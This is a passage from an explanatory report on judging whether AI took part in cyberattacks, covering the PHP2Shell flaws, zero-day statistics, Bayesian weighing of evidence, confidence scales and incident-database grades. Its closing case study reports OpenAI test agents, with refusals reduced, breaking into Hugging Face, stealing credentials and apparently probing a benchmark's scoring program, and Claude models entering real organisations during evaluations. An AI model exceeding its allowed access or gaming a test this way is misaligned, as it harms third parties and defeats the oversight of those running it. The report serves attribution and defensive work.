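- A comparison with what people and conventional tools find in the same code for a similar effort.

The number of failed runs can change what a result means. Suppose a model finds a flaw in one run out of 200, at $25 a run. If a tester published only the successful run, the discovery would appear to cost $25, when the expected cost is $5,000. That is still cheap for a criminal group planning a mass attack, and 200 runs would give the group a 63% chance of at least one success. But somebody would also have to check the false reports from the other runs.

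A model's training date doesn't fully rule out prior knowledge of a vulnerability. One of the PHP2Shell weaknesses had been in a public bug report since 2020, so a model trained long before the disclosure could have learned about it.

A failed rerun is also hard to interpret. The researchers at the security company Calif who found PHP2Shell had not expected anything critical, because others had already done extensive AI-assisted audits of the same code. Calif's *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities* reports that they succeeded within days after asking questions related to a person's earlier findings. Someone who repeated the search with a general prompt might have failed and wrongly concluded that AI could not have helped.

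### PHP2Shell

About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026, its developers released fixes for two flaws, known together as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. In *PHP2Shell*, Constantin (2026) reported the news under a headline that credited AI with finding two critical flaws. The name PHP2Shell was soon used for several different events, and the evidence that AI was involved differs for each.

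| Event | Date in 2026 | AI's part |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers find the flaws | August | Helped people find them |
| First recorded attack attempt | 17 October | Unknown |
| Details leak | 19 to 21 October | None known |
| Hundreds of public exploits appear | From 20 October | Probably wrote many of them |
| Attackers break into firewalls | Mostly 23 and 24 October | Probably helped write the scripts |

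#### The discovery

The security researcher Stefan Esser found a related flaw in PHP's handling of memory limits in 2004. In 2020, a user reported that long variables could exhaust the memory and leave temporary files behind. A security audit found the same problem in 2024, but the auditors did not prove that an attacker could exploit it. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) adds that PHP's security team struggled to choose a fix. Its engineers worried about breaking compatibility, creating new ways to knock servers offline, or requiring changes to many third-party extensions.

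Calif began its search after OpenAI invited it to join Patch the Planet, a programme that gives open-source projects access to restricted security models. It found one way to run code on a WordPress server, then two more reliable methods for common PHP set-ups, and reported the flaws on 11 August. People had already known about one of the weaknesses for six years. The advance in 2026 was discovering how dangerous it was and what else an attack required. AI very probably contributed, but Calif traces its success to questions based on Esser's work, so "AI-aided" describes the discovery better than "AI found".

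The accounts also differ on who found the flaws. Calif credits itself, OpenAI and another security company, Wiz. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, reports that Calif found them and that OpenAI and Wiz later verified them. Greig reports that OpenAI, Wiz and a third company, Trail of Bits, also found them in audits, and that Calif credited another researcher with the initial discovery. If several teams found the flaws independently within a few months, an attacker with a similar model could plausibly have found them too, but there is much less reason to think so if the others only checked Calif's work.

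OpenAI also said that frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did. This may well be right, but a record of the researchers' search can't show it, because an attacker who had found the flaws earlier would have kept them secret.

#### The leak and the first attempts

Rumours appeared on social media on 19 October. Calif then published a video of its exploit by mistake, and copies kept circulating after it deleted the original. Early on 21 October, the security company Chainguard released software containing the fix before PHP did, which gave attackers a chance to study it. The PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, blames people, not AI, for all of this.

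The leak cannot easily explain the first known attempt, which Amazon traced to 17 October, two days before the rumours (Greig, 2026, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*). Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, suggests that skilled attackers either stole the details or found the flaws independently. If they found the flaws independently, they could have used AI or worked by hand from the 2020 bug report. An investigator should therefore record AI's role in this attempt as unknown. The leak is a simpler explanation for OffSeq's first recorded attempt, about 16 hours before the patch, because rumours were already public by then.

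#### The public exploits

Otto reports that hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days of the patch, most of which didn't work and were likely AI-generated. This is a reasonable judgement about the group as a whole, because chatbots make it easy to produce code that looks right but fails. But failure alone is not a sign of AI. Calif recalls that fake exploits for the 2004 flaw also circulated, designed to break into the computer of anyone who ran them. In any case, the exploits Otto describes were written after the flaw was public, so they are evidence about who wrote them, not about who found the flaw.

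The number of attacks is just as easy to misread. *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts by 22 October, while German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. Security firms linked some attempts to botnets, networks of hijacked devices that can send such requests without an AI model. One tool in OffSeq's records put "p2shell" in its requests, so its author had probably picked up the flaw's public name rather than found the flaw independently.

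Part of the confusion came from the word "exploitation". Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at the security company Expel, told Greig that some firms used it to mean targeted attacks by capable groups, while others counted attempts with laboratory code that did not work. The security company Sophos reported a successful attack and then retracted the report. Investigators should confirm that a vulnerability was exploited before asking whether AI was involved.

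#### The confirmed attacks

By 29 October, the monitoring company GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks. Dream, an Israeli security company, reported the most detailed case. Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, gives Dream's count as 24 firewalls, while The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) gives 25 servers. The attacker narrowed about 19,000 firewalls visible on the internet to 240 by version and country, then ran a program that attacked them in turn, all of which a fixed script could do.

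The evidence of AI use is a consistent structure and commenting style across nearly 40 scripts, an installed copy of Claude Code, and an AI-powered attack tool set up to use DeepSeek and Kimi models. Together these make it likely that AI helped write the scripts. However, Dream's list of recovered material includes exploit code and attack logs but no agent session logs, so the evidence supports no claim stronger than "AI-assisted".

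Dream also says the exploit was not copied from any public one and appeared to be independently developed. This describes the exploit code, not the discovery of the flaws. Most of the attacks came two or three days after the patch. By then, researchers at VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, had developed their own way past the main obstacle to a working exploit. A capable attacker therefore did not need to find the flaws, with or without AI.

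Dream attributes the campaign to a Chinese actor partly because the attacker used DeepSeek and Kimi, which are Chinese models. This is weak evidence, since people anywhere can use them.

### Counts of zero-days and recorded flaws

A sudden rise in discoveries might be evidence of AI even when no single case is clear. Otto reports that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. If zero-days occurred independently at a steady rate of 11 per month, 22 or more would occur in about one month in 440. They are not fully independent, because one attacker may use several in a single campaign, but the rise is probably not due to chance alone.

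The cause of the rise is much less certain. Google's figure counts zero-days that attackers were caught using, regardless of how they found them. AI-aided searches by attackers would raise it, but so would better detection by defenders. Attackers might also be using up flaws they had saved for years, for fear that a defender's model would soon find them. Google would need to know how attackers found a good share of the 22 to choose between these explanations. Even in its May case, the evidence for AI discovery was weaker than the evidence for AI authorship.

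The total number of recorded flaws also includes those that defenders find. Sansec's *Claude finds 353 zero-days on Packagist* (2026) describes 353 flaws that the security company found by running a model over add-ons for online shops. Sansec calls them zero-days because the add-ons' makers did not know about them, whereas Google counts only those that attackers have used. Adding Sansec's 353 to Google's count would make attackers look far more active than they were.

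The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit needs similar care, because it can hold steady while the number of exploited flaws rises. If the share stays at 1% while the number of recorded flaws doubles from 50,000 to 100,000, the number of exploited flaws also doubles, from 500 to 1,000.

Such an increase would not show that attackers had found more flaws with AI. Defenders' discoveries also give attackers more published flaws and patches to work from, as PHP2Shell did. The share for a recent year may also rise later, because attackers can start using a flaw months after it enters the catalogue.

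## Combining the evidence and stating confidence

An investigator often ends up with several pieces of evidence that point the same way, none of them conclusive. Combining them takes five steps:

1. State one claim.
2. List the other explanations for the same evidence.
3. For each piece of evidence, ask how much more probable it is under the claim than under the rival explanations.
4. Check whether the pieces are independent, so that nothing counts twice.
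5. Work out the conclusion and say what new evidence would change it.

Security firms use similar steps for actor attribution. In *Threat Attribution Framework*, Hilt describes how TrendAI scores each piece of evidence, tests the strongest alternative explanation, and raises its confidence only once the evidence rules that alternative out. A review board must approve any permanent name for a group. Requiring investigators to rule out the alternative is sensible when naming groups, since a wrong name can mislead defenders for years. The requirement is too strict for judging AI's role from a victim's logs, because investigators can seldom rule out a skilled person with scripts. They can still say how much more probable an agent is.

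### One claim and its rivals

The claim "AI was used" is too vague to test, because it would be true even if the attacker only asked a chatbot to translate an error message. A better claim names the system, the period and what the AI did, for example "an agent chose the commands on the file-transfer server between 14:00 and 14:10".

UK government guidance on forensic science asks experts to weigh their findings against mutually exclusive propositions. For the commands in an incident, these could be that an agent chose them, that a scanner produced them, or that a person with scripts produced them. An authorised security test is not a separate alternative, because testers use agents too.

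The list should include a person who makes all the decisions but has an AI carry them out. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), an interview study on detecting AI systems that have escaped human control, found almost no observable difference between autonomous and human-directed AI in a single action, such as the response to a firewall block. A quick, fitting command may therefore show that a model wrote it, but not whether a person told the model what to do. The gaps between commands are better evidence of human direction or its absence.

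Evidence can be strong for one claim and weak for another. Code style, for example, can help identify who wrote a script but is weak evidence of who ran it. A presentation published by NIST, the US standards institute, calls it a "relevance fallacy" to look only at how strong the evidence is. Weak evidence about what someone did can be more useful than strong evidence about where a trace came from.

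### From evidence to probability

*The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) gives the standard rule for updating a belief with a likelihood ratio:

odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% means odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a probability.

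The prosecutor's fallacy is to confuse the probability of the evidence given an explanation with the probability of the explanation given the evidence. An investigator would commit it by assuming that if a detector wrongly flags 10% of human-written scripts, 90% of its flags must be correct. For the illustrative detector described earlier, only 47% of flags were correct when AI had written 100 of 1,000 scripts.

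In court, the expert supplies only the likelihood ratio, and the judge or jury supplies the prior, which is the probability before considering the evidence. ENFSI (2024), the European network of forensic science institutes, applies this framework to all forensic disciplines. Incident investigators usually must also give a conclusion, because their readers have to decide what to do. They can still publish the ratios separately, so a reader who disagrees with the prior can redo the calculation.

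### A worked example

In the invented freight company's case, the attacker sent 60 commands in one session, 5 to 15 seconds apart, and corrected each error with the next command. Suppose the investigators also recovered a script with tutorial-like comments. To assess the claim that an agent chose the steps, they start from a prior of 20% and assign likelihood ratios of 2 for speed, 6 for adaptation and 1.5 for the comments in the script. All of these numbers are illustrative.

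The three ratios multiply to 18. The prior odds of 0.25 become 4.5, which is a probability of 82%.

Each ratio compares the agent with a mixture of rivals, and the average can hide a weak result against the most serious one. Suppose the investigators had divided the other 80% of the prior between a scanner and a person using scripts or a chatbot:

| Explanation | Prior | Chance of such adaptation | Likelihood ratio for an agent |
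|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 20% | 60% | |
| Person with scripts or a chatbot | 30% | 25% | 2.4 |
| Scanner | 50% | 1% | 60 |
| Both rivals, weighted by prior | 80% | 10% | 6 |

The ratio is as high as 6 largely because the evidence nearly rules out scanners. When an agent is compared only with a person, the same evidence gives a ratio of just 2.4. Once the investigators have accounted for the adaptation, a person makes up about 94% of the remaining probability that no agent was involved. They should therefore judge the code traces mainly by whether a person's script would also contain them.

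#### Checking for independence

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent under each explanation, meaning that if the explanation is true, learning one piece does not change the probability of the next. Speed and adaptation are probably not independent. The adaptation is good evidence because the fitting responses came within seconds, so any session that shows it must also be fast. Speed then adds nothing, and the two together have a ratio of 6. This lowers the overall ratio from 18 to 9, the odds to 2.25 and the probability to 69%.

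Published reports can overlap in the same way. The AI Incident Database lists articles on the GTG-1002 campaign from many outlets, including the Guardian and the New York Times, but they all appear to rely on Anthropic's account. A second article adds almost no evidence unless its reporter saw something other than that account.

#### Choosing the prior

With a prior of 5% and the original ratios, the probability is 49%. If the investigators also treat speed and adaptation as one signal, the probability falls to 32%.

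Neither 5% nor 20% has good data behind it. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) argues that AI attacks are probably more common than any security firm can prove, because the victim's monitoring data often contains no sign of AI help. In one case, Sophos could prove AI help only because the attacker's development framework was on a device Sophos could examine. This is a good reason not to assume AI use is rare. But AI help includes a person asking a chatbot for code, so the argument is much weaker evidence of how often AI agents choose the steps of an attack.

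A report can avoid this problem by stating how high the prior must be for the claim to be more likely true than false. With a combined ratio of 9, agents would have to choose the steps in more than 10% of comparable intrusions. Readers may find it easier to judge whether that is plausible than whether 69% is correct.

#### Evidence that would change the result

Investigators should also include evidence that counts against the claim. Suppose the server contained a planted instruction to AI agents, and the attacker ignored it. If 60% of AI agents and 95% of other attackers would ignore it, the likelihood ratio is 0.63, and the probability that the attacker was an AI agent falls from 69% to 59%. Omitting this evidence because "nothing happened" would bias the result towards AI.

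Investigators can also use the calculation to work out how much more evidence they need. To raise the probability from 69% to 95%, they would need another independent piece of evidence with a ratio of about 8. Starting from 32%, they would need a ratio of about 40. An agent's session log with the same commands at the same times could easily have a ratio that high. A prepared script containing the whole sequence, with a trustworthy date before the attack, would be similarly strong evidence against the claim.

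### Likelihood and confidence

Likelihood is how probable a claim is, and confidence is how good the evidence and reasoning behind the likelihood estimate are. Two investigators may both estimate a likelihood of 69%, but one who used a complete server log and measured error rates can have more confidence in that estimate than one who relied on a few lines in a news story.

The US standard for expressing both is ICD 203, a directive that dates from 2007. The US Intelligence Community lists revisions in January 2015 and June 2023. ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, published the 2015 version as *Analytic Standards* (2015). That version defines seven bands of probability, and the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) has seven of its own.

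| ICD 203 term | ICD 203 range | UK term | UK range (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
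| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% or more |

The scales are similar but not interchangeable. A probability of 42% is "unlikely" on the US scale and a "realistic possibility" on the UK scale, and most readers would find the British phrase more alarming. A report should therefore state which scale it uses.

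The results of the worked example fall into three different bands:

| Assumptions | Result | ICD 203 | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% prior, three separate signals | 82% | Very likely | Highly likely |
| 20% prior, speed and adaptation as one signal | 69% | Likely | Likely |
| 5% prior, three separate signals | 49% | Roughly even chance | Realistic possibility |

With the lower prior and the merged signal together, the claim becomes "unlikely" on both scales. The investigators saw the same session each time, so the differences come entirely from their assumptions. The merged signal is the better reading of this evidence, so if they keep the 20% prior, they should say "likely".

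#### Rating confidence

The UK system rates confidence as high, moderate or low. Analysts consider how good their information is, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex or changeable the subject is. They also explain where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, how to reduce it.

ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. The rule doesn't bind companies, but following it would have made Google's May 2026 assessment clearer, because one version combined "high confidence" with "likely".

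This separation has not solved the problem within the US agencies. A critique from the National Intelligence University (2024), written in 2019, says that ICD 203 never defined the confidence levels, so agencies used different criteria and analysts tended to default to "moderate". It adds that the two judgements depend on many of the same factors. An analyst can sensibly call an invasion probable with moderate confidence, but not almost certain with low confidence, because poor evidence can't justify near-certainty.

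One remedy is to base the confidence rating on how much the result varies with the assumptions. The UK guidance supports this because it treats confidence partly as a sign of how easily a judgement could change. In the worked example, reasonable assumptions give results from 32% to 82%, so confidence should be low. If the same range of assumptions had given 88% to 94%, the investigators could have claimed high confidence, provided their evidence was authentic and complete.

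### How exact the numbers are

*The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* notes that experts disagree about how to estimate likelihood ratios. Estimating them is even harder for AI attribution, because few researchers have measured how often human attackers and scanners produce the patterns that investigators associate with agents. If the true ratio for adaptation in the example could be anywhere from 3 to 12, the 69% could be between 53% and 82%. Similarly, the UK government uses words instead of percentages because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, so a figure would look more precise than it is.

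The calculation is still worth doing because it makes the investigators write down assumptions they would otherwise leave unstated. A critic can then challenge the prior or the ratio for adaptation, which is more useful than arguing about whether the attack "looks like AI". The calculation also makes double counting easier to notice than it would be in a paragraph that lists one suspicious sign after another.

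A formal method can't make up for weak evidence, but it can show that the evidence is weak. *CLOUDBURST* (2026), which studied how to identify attackers from beacons planted in cloud systems, used Bayesian updating to choose among ten candidates. The researchers wanted a probability of at least 85% for an attribution, but the highest they obtained was about 52%. If all ten candidates started out equally probable, reaching 52% required a combined likelihood ratio of nearly 10, so the evidence was informative but insufficient. An analyst working without numbers might have picked the leading candidate and called the match strong.

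### What "confirmed" means

Databases of AI-related attacks compress all of this into a single grade. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), published at hackingincidents.ai, collects reported attacks since 2023 in which someone states or credibly suspects that attackers used AI. It has three grades:

- "Confirmed" means that the model's provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that AI was used, and cites evidence such as provider records, recovered prompts or malware that calls a model.
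- "Strong" means that a credible firm or agency infers AI use from artefacts, such as code that a model seems to have written.
- "Suspected" means that AI use is plausible but the evidence is thin, second-hand or based on the attacker's own claim.

These definitions usefully separate direct records from inference. On 17 November 2026, the database listed 289 incidents: 146 confirmed, 110 strong and 33 suspected. Only 57 had two or more independent publishers. Another 201 had one, and the remaining 31 came only from another incident database. Even if all 57 were confirmed, 89 of the 146 confirmed incidents (61%) would still lack a second independent publisher.

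The grade therefore describes who made the statement and what kind of evidence they cited. It does not mean that anyone else checked the claim, though many readers will assume so, and some professional scales do require such a check for their top rating. CERT-EU's *Cyber Threat Intelligence Framework*, from the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, uses a NATO system that rates the reliability of a source from A to F and the credibility of its information from 1 to 6. The top credibility rating requires confirmation by other sources, so information from a completely reliable source reporting alone would get at most A2, "probably true". CERT-EU still uses A2 information in its reports, so a claim that lacks a second source can be kept as long as it is labeled accurately.

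OECD's *Google Thwarts First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit Attempt* (2026) uses "confirmed" even more loosely. It describes AI authorship of the exploit as confirmed by features such as educational docstrings. Under the definitions at hackingincidents.ai, an inference from code style would be rated only "strong".

#### When one party has all the data

A claim from a single source is stronger if others can repeat the check. If a security firm finds malware containing a prompt, any other firm with a copy can look for the prompt, but when a provider reports what it saw in its own records, outsiders have to trust its honesty and its interpretation. GTG-1002 would qualify as "confirmed" on Anthropic's statement, although Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, so "confirmed" in such a case can only mean that the holder of the records vouches for them.

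Governments have asked for the same trust. *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0*, a law review article, notes that in October 2016 two US agencies blamed Russia for the hack of the Democratic National Committee in a statement that gave no evidence. An attribution can be correct even if outsiders can't check it, but they can then judge it only by the source's reputation.

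Victims are often best placed to provide an independent second source. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) explains that the victim sees an agent's actions, accounts and network traffic, while the model's provider holds the session and the customer's account. It proposes a protocol that would let a victim send the provider details of an interaction, which the provider could use to find the session that produced it. Matching commands and times in the two sets of records would be much stronger confirmation than a dozen articles based on the provider's announcement. The protocol would not work for open-weight models that attackers run themselves.

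#### What the grades leave out

Each grade applies to the claim that attackers used AI. The database separately classifies how much of the attack the AI ran. It lists 25 incidents in which the AI ran the attack on its own, 67 in which it was semi-autonomous and 197 in which it assisted a human. Putting "confirmed" next to "ran on its own" could easily mislead a reader, because the provider's records may establish that AI took part without ruling out human intervention.

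The counts are also unsuitable as a prior for the worked example because the entries, like Anthropic's 832 banned accounts, all involve known or suspected AI use, and some are not intrusions. All five entries for 2023, for example, involve faked voices or faces. AI ran at least part of the attack in 79 of the 177 incidents listed for 2026 (45%), compared with none of the 27 listed for 2024, but better detection may explain part of the increase.

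*Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, 2026) announced the database in Miessler's security newsletter and acknowledged that it has missed some incidents and got others wrong. The site lists the number of independent publishers beside the grades, so readers can at least see how few cases have more than one. Adding a column for who has examined the underlying evidence would be more useful. EuRepoC's *Methodology* describes a more demanding process for a European database of politically significant cyber incidents. Experts code each incident against 60 criteria, internal and external reviewers check the coding, and the team updates its assessment of the attribution evidence as new data arrives.

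### A model statement

The freight company's investigators could publish a short summary followed by a verdict on each of the five claims contained in "AI did it", because a single grade or percentage can't cover them all. ODNI asks for a clear main message at the start, which is also the part journalists are most likely to quote. Here that message could be: "An AI agent likely chose the commands after the break-in. We have low confidence in this judgement because we do not have the agent's session log."

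The rest of the statement uses ICD 203 terms and assumes that the company has confirmed that nobody had permission to test its server.

| Claim | Likelihood | Confidence and reasons | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI found the flaw | Very unlikely | Moderate. The researcher who reported the flaw in March describes finding it by hand, but nobody else has seen the notes. | Records of an AI search before the March report |
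| AI wrote the exploit | Likely | Low. The only evidence is the style of a recovered copy. | The prompts, earlier drafts or an older version by a person |
| AI chose and ran the steps after the break-in | Likely | Low. The attacker corrected errors within seconds, but the result depends heavily on the prior. We cannot tell whether a person approved the theft. | The agent's session log, or a prepared script with the same commands |
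| A particular model was used | No judgement | We have no configuration file, provider record or reliable match in writing style. | Any of these |
| A particular person or organisation directed the attack | No judgement | An extortion gang uses the same tools, but anyone can download them. | Account or payment records, or a mistake by the operator |

"No judgement" is appropriate only if the evidence does not favour any answer. ODNI also tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements merely to reduce the risk of being wrong, so investigators should not use the phrase for every uncertain claim. They should also say which parts of a statement rest on assumptions. The most important assumption in this statement is the 20% prior for the third claim.

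### What to publish

A reader can check the statement only with access to some of the evidence. Investigators should publish as much of the following as they safely can:

- The exact claim, with the systems and period it covers, and the scale that defines words such as "likely".
- The rival explanations, the prior and the likelihood ratios, with a range for each number and the result under the least favourable reasonable assumptions.
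- The relevant log entries with their original times, including failed commands and long pauses. Investigators should explain how they separated simultaneous sessions and counted actions.
- The prompts, session logs, scripts and configuration files that support the claim, or short extracts from them, without passwords, personal data or working exploit code.
- A list of the important decisions in the attack and who or what made each one, where the records show it. ATT&CK codes alone would not show this.
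- Indicators of compromise, even though they seldom bear on AI's part in the attack.
- The questions that investigators put to model providers and the answers, including refusals to answer.
- The fingerprints of the original files, who had access to them, and which tools and versions the analysts used, as Qintel's *From Chatter to Chain of Custody* recommends. A matching fingerprint shows that a file has not changed since the investigators recorded it, but not that it was genuine when they found it.
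- The name of anyone outside the organisation who examined the evidence, what they were allowed to see, and whether the organisation could edit their findings.
- A dated record of corrections, so that people who quoted an earlier version can tell what changed and why.

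## The Hugging Face intrusion, checked against OpenAI's records

Investigators seldom find out whether an AI attribution was right, but the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face is an exception. Hugging Face published its judgement before it knew who was responsible, and five days later OpenAI announced that its own agents had broken in. OpenAI has since published enough detail for outsiders to check each claim in that judgement.

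### The two accounts

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) stated that an autonomous AI agent system had driven the intrusion "end to end". The system had taken many thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes (isolated computing environments), and its framework appeared to be based on one made for security research. Hugging Face named no culprit and did not know which model the agents used. It suggested either a hosted model that had been jailbroken (tricked into ignoring its restrictions) or an open-weight model with no restrictions.

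On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents had run on a combination of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. OpenAI had been testing the models internally on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models find and exploit software flaws, and had reduced their tendency to refuse such work. A week later, it described the unreleased model as a research prototype it had never meant to release.

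Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, noted that this wording did not rule out other models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said only that the company had mentioned two. OpenAI had all the records but took five weeks to publish a definite list. In its technical report of 26 August, it confirmed that two models took part and that the research prototype did most of the work.

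### Scoring the first statement

| Claim | Hugging Face on 16 July | OpenAI's later account | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI found the flaws | No explicit claim | Agents found and used zero-days in Hugging Face's systems | Not tested |
| AI wrote the exploits | Implied by "end to end" | Agents wrote exploits and tools and shared them | Right |
| AI chose and ran the steps | Yes, autonomously | No person directed the actions | Right |
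| A particular model was used | Unknown, with two suggestions | Mainly an internal prototype, with GPT-5.6 Sol in a smaller part | Both suggestions wrong |
| A particular person or organisation directed it | Nobody named | OpenAI ran the test, but nobody directed the intrusion | No judgement made |

Hugging Face was right about autonomy, but it stated the claim as fact, without giving a likelihood or level of confidence. Thomas Wolf, one of its founders, was more cautious on 22 July, when he recalled the investigation and wrote that the traces "suggest serious AI involvement". Hugging Face's first statement also included no commands or times, so readers had to trust the claim until the company published a detailed timeline on 27 July.

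A victim's logs could hardly have ruled out a person who occasionally gave the agents instructions. It would have been more careful to say on 16 July that AI agents almost certainly chose most of the steps, and to add in a separate sentence that human direction was still possible. OpenAI could rule out human direction because it had the agents' instructions and written reasoning.

Hugging Face's suggestions about the model were wrong because they left out a developer running its own model with the safeguards turned down. They covered only an outsider who had defeated a provider's safeguards and an outsider who needed no provider. The first suggestion nearly fits GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells as a hosted model, but nobody had jailbroken it. An investigator who followed that suggestion would have looked for a customer's account, and none was involved.

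An incomplete list of explanations does more damage in a formal calculation. If investigators divide all the prior probability between two explanations and both are wrong, the true explanation starts at zero, and no likelihood ratio can raise it. If they had instead kept 5% for "something else" and then found a clue 100 times more probable under that heading than under the other two, the probability of "something else" would have risen to 84%. Hugging Face did not commit to either suggestion and accurately stated that the model was unknown.

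Hugging Face's description of the framework was closer to the truth, since the agents were taking a security test.

The company did not say who had found the flaws, and the type of flaw would not have helped it decide. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company's later admission that a capable human attacker could have found and exploited the same flaws. The agents' reasoning showed that the agents had found them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) prints short extracts in which agents work out how a flaw behaves and then celebrate when the exploit succeeds.

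#### The agents' purpose

No person chose Hugging Face as the victim, although Conscia's advice was that the choice of victim and of what to steal reflects a human aim. The choice was still informative. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's finding that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection with ExploitGym or the related test CyberGym. Few ordinary thieves would want only those datasets, which suggested that the intruder was a person or an AI taking the test.

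The datasets were less reliable evidence of the motive. Hugging Face believed the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI's first disclosure gave the same explanation. But METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and they concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked.

Legal responsibility is a separate matter. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general has begun to investigate it.

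### How the companies linked the two incidents

Neither company identified OpenAI's agents by studying their style, speed or tools. The link came from a routine request to cancel some stolen credentials.

According to its technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but saw no connection with Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account at another company, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the attack.

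Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that OpenAI realised during this exchange that the two incidents were the same, although he dates the first contact to 16 July. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* gives a similar account. Both rely on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, so they do not independently confirm each other.

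OpenAI was properly cautious about the match. In its technical report, it says the two credentials made a connection possible. It considers the case stronger because Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account at the other company.

A credential match proves more when fewer people could have had the credential. The agents used some Hugging Face credentials that were already exposed on the public internet, where any intruder might have found them, and took others from inside Hugging Face's systems. A match on a credential from inside is far stronger evidence, because an unrelated intruder would also have had to break in. OpenAI does not specify in its account of the match which kind the two matching credentials were. The storage account has a similar weakness, since its credential had been public. The server name could in principle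 have been planted to mislead investigators. But an unrelated intruder is very unlikely to have reproduced all three matches, whether by coincidence or design.

The match linked OpenAI's agents to the intrusion, but a person at OpenAI who attacked Hugging Face by hand could have left the same credentials in the same account. The verdict that the agents had acted without human direction therefore depended on their transcripts.

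The two companies had been in touch three days earlier without making the connection. OpenAI had not yet found the files, and it asked about damage to its own data. A victim that wants to know whether a provider's model was involved should therefore send the provider something specific to search for, such as stolen credentials, storage accounts, or commands with their exact times. The victim and provider can compare digital fingerprints of the credentials, so neither has to reveal the originals.

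The dates of peak activity also agree. Hugging Face counted the most attacker actions on 11 July, the same day that messages between the agents peaked in METR's analysis of OpenAI's data. This match is modest evidence by itself, but an hour-by-hour comparison could provide much stronger evidence.

#### Searching without a victim's report

A provider can also search its own records without waiting for a victim to report an incident. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which a Claude model had entered a real organisation's systems. Anthropic used AI agents to read about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and in August Anthropic found a fourth case among them,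 from January.

A provider's statement that it found no match is therefore weaker evidence than a match would be. How much weaker depends on which records the provider searched and what it searched for, so the provider should state both with its result.

### The tempo of the attack

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from the 107.8 hours between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) gives daily action counts, which can be used to calculate the rates.

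| Date | Recovered actions | Minutes covered | Actions per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | 1,292 | 2.9 |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 1,440 | 0.8 |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 1,440 | 5.3 |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 1,440 | 2.7 |
| 13 July | 1,130 | 854 | 1.3 |
| Whole period | About 17,600 | 6,466 | 2.7 |

The intrusion averaged one action every 22 seconds, or one every 11 seconds on the busiest day. A simple script sending one command per second would have finished all 17,600 actions in under five hours. One person could not have kept up the average pace for four and a half days, but a team working in shifts could have. Hugging Face described the attack as running at "machine speed". That may be true of particular moments, but the averages don't establish it.

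Hugging Face also grouped the 17,600 actions into about 6,280 clusters, and counting those instead gives one per minute.

The rates also don't measure how fast any one agent worked, since several hundred slow agents can produce the same total as one fast agent. METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and about 700 of them had joined the attack. If those 700 had shared the recovered actions equally, each would have taken only 25 over the whole period. Hugging Face's timeline refers throughout to a single agent, which suggests that the number of agents was hard for the victim to see.

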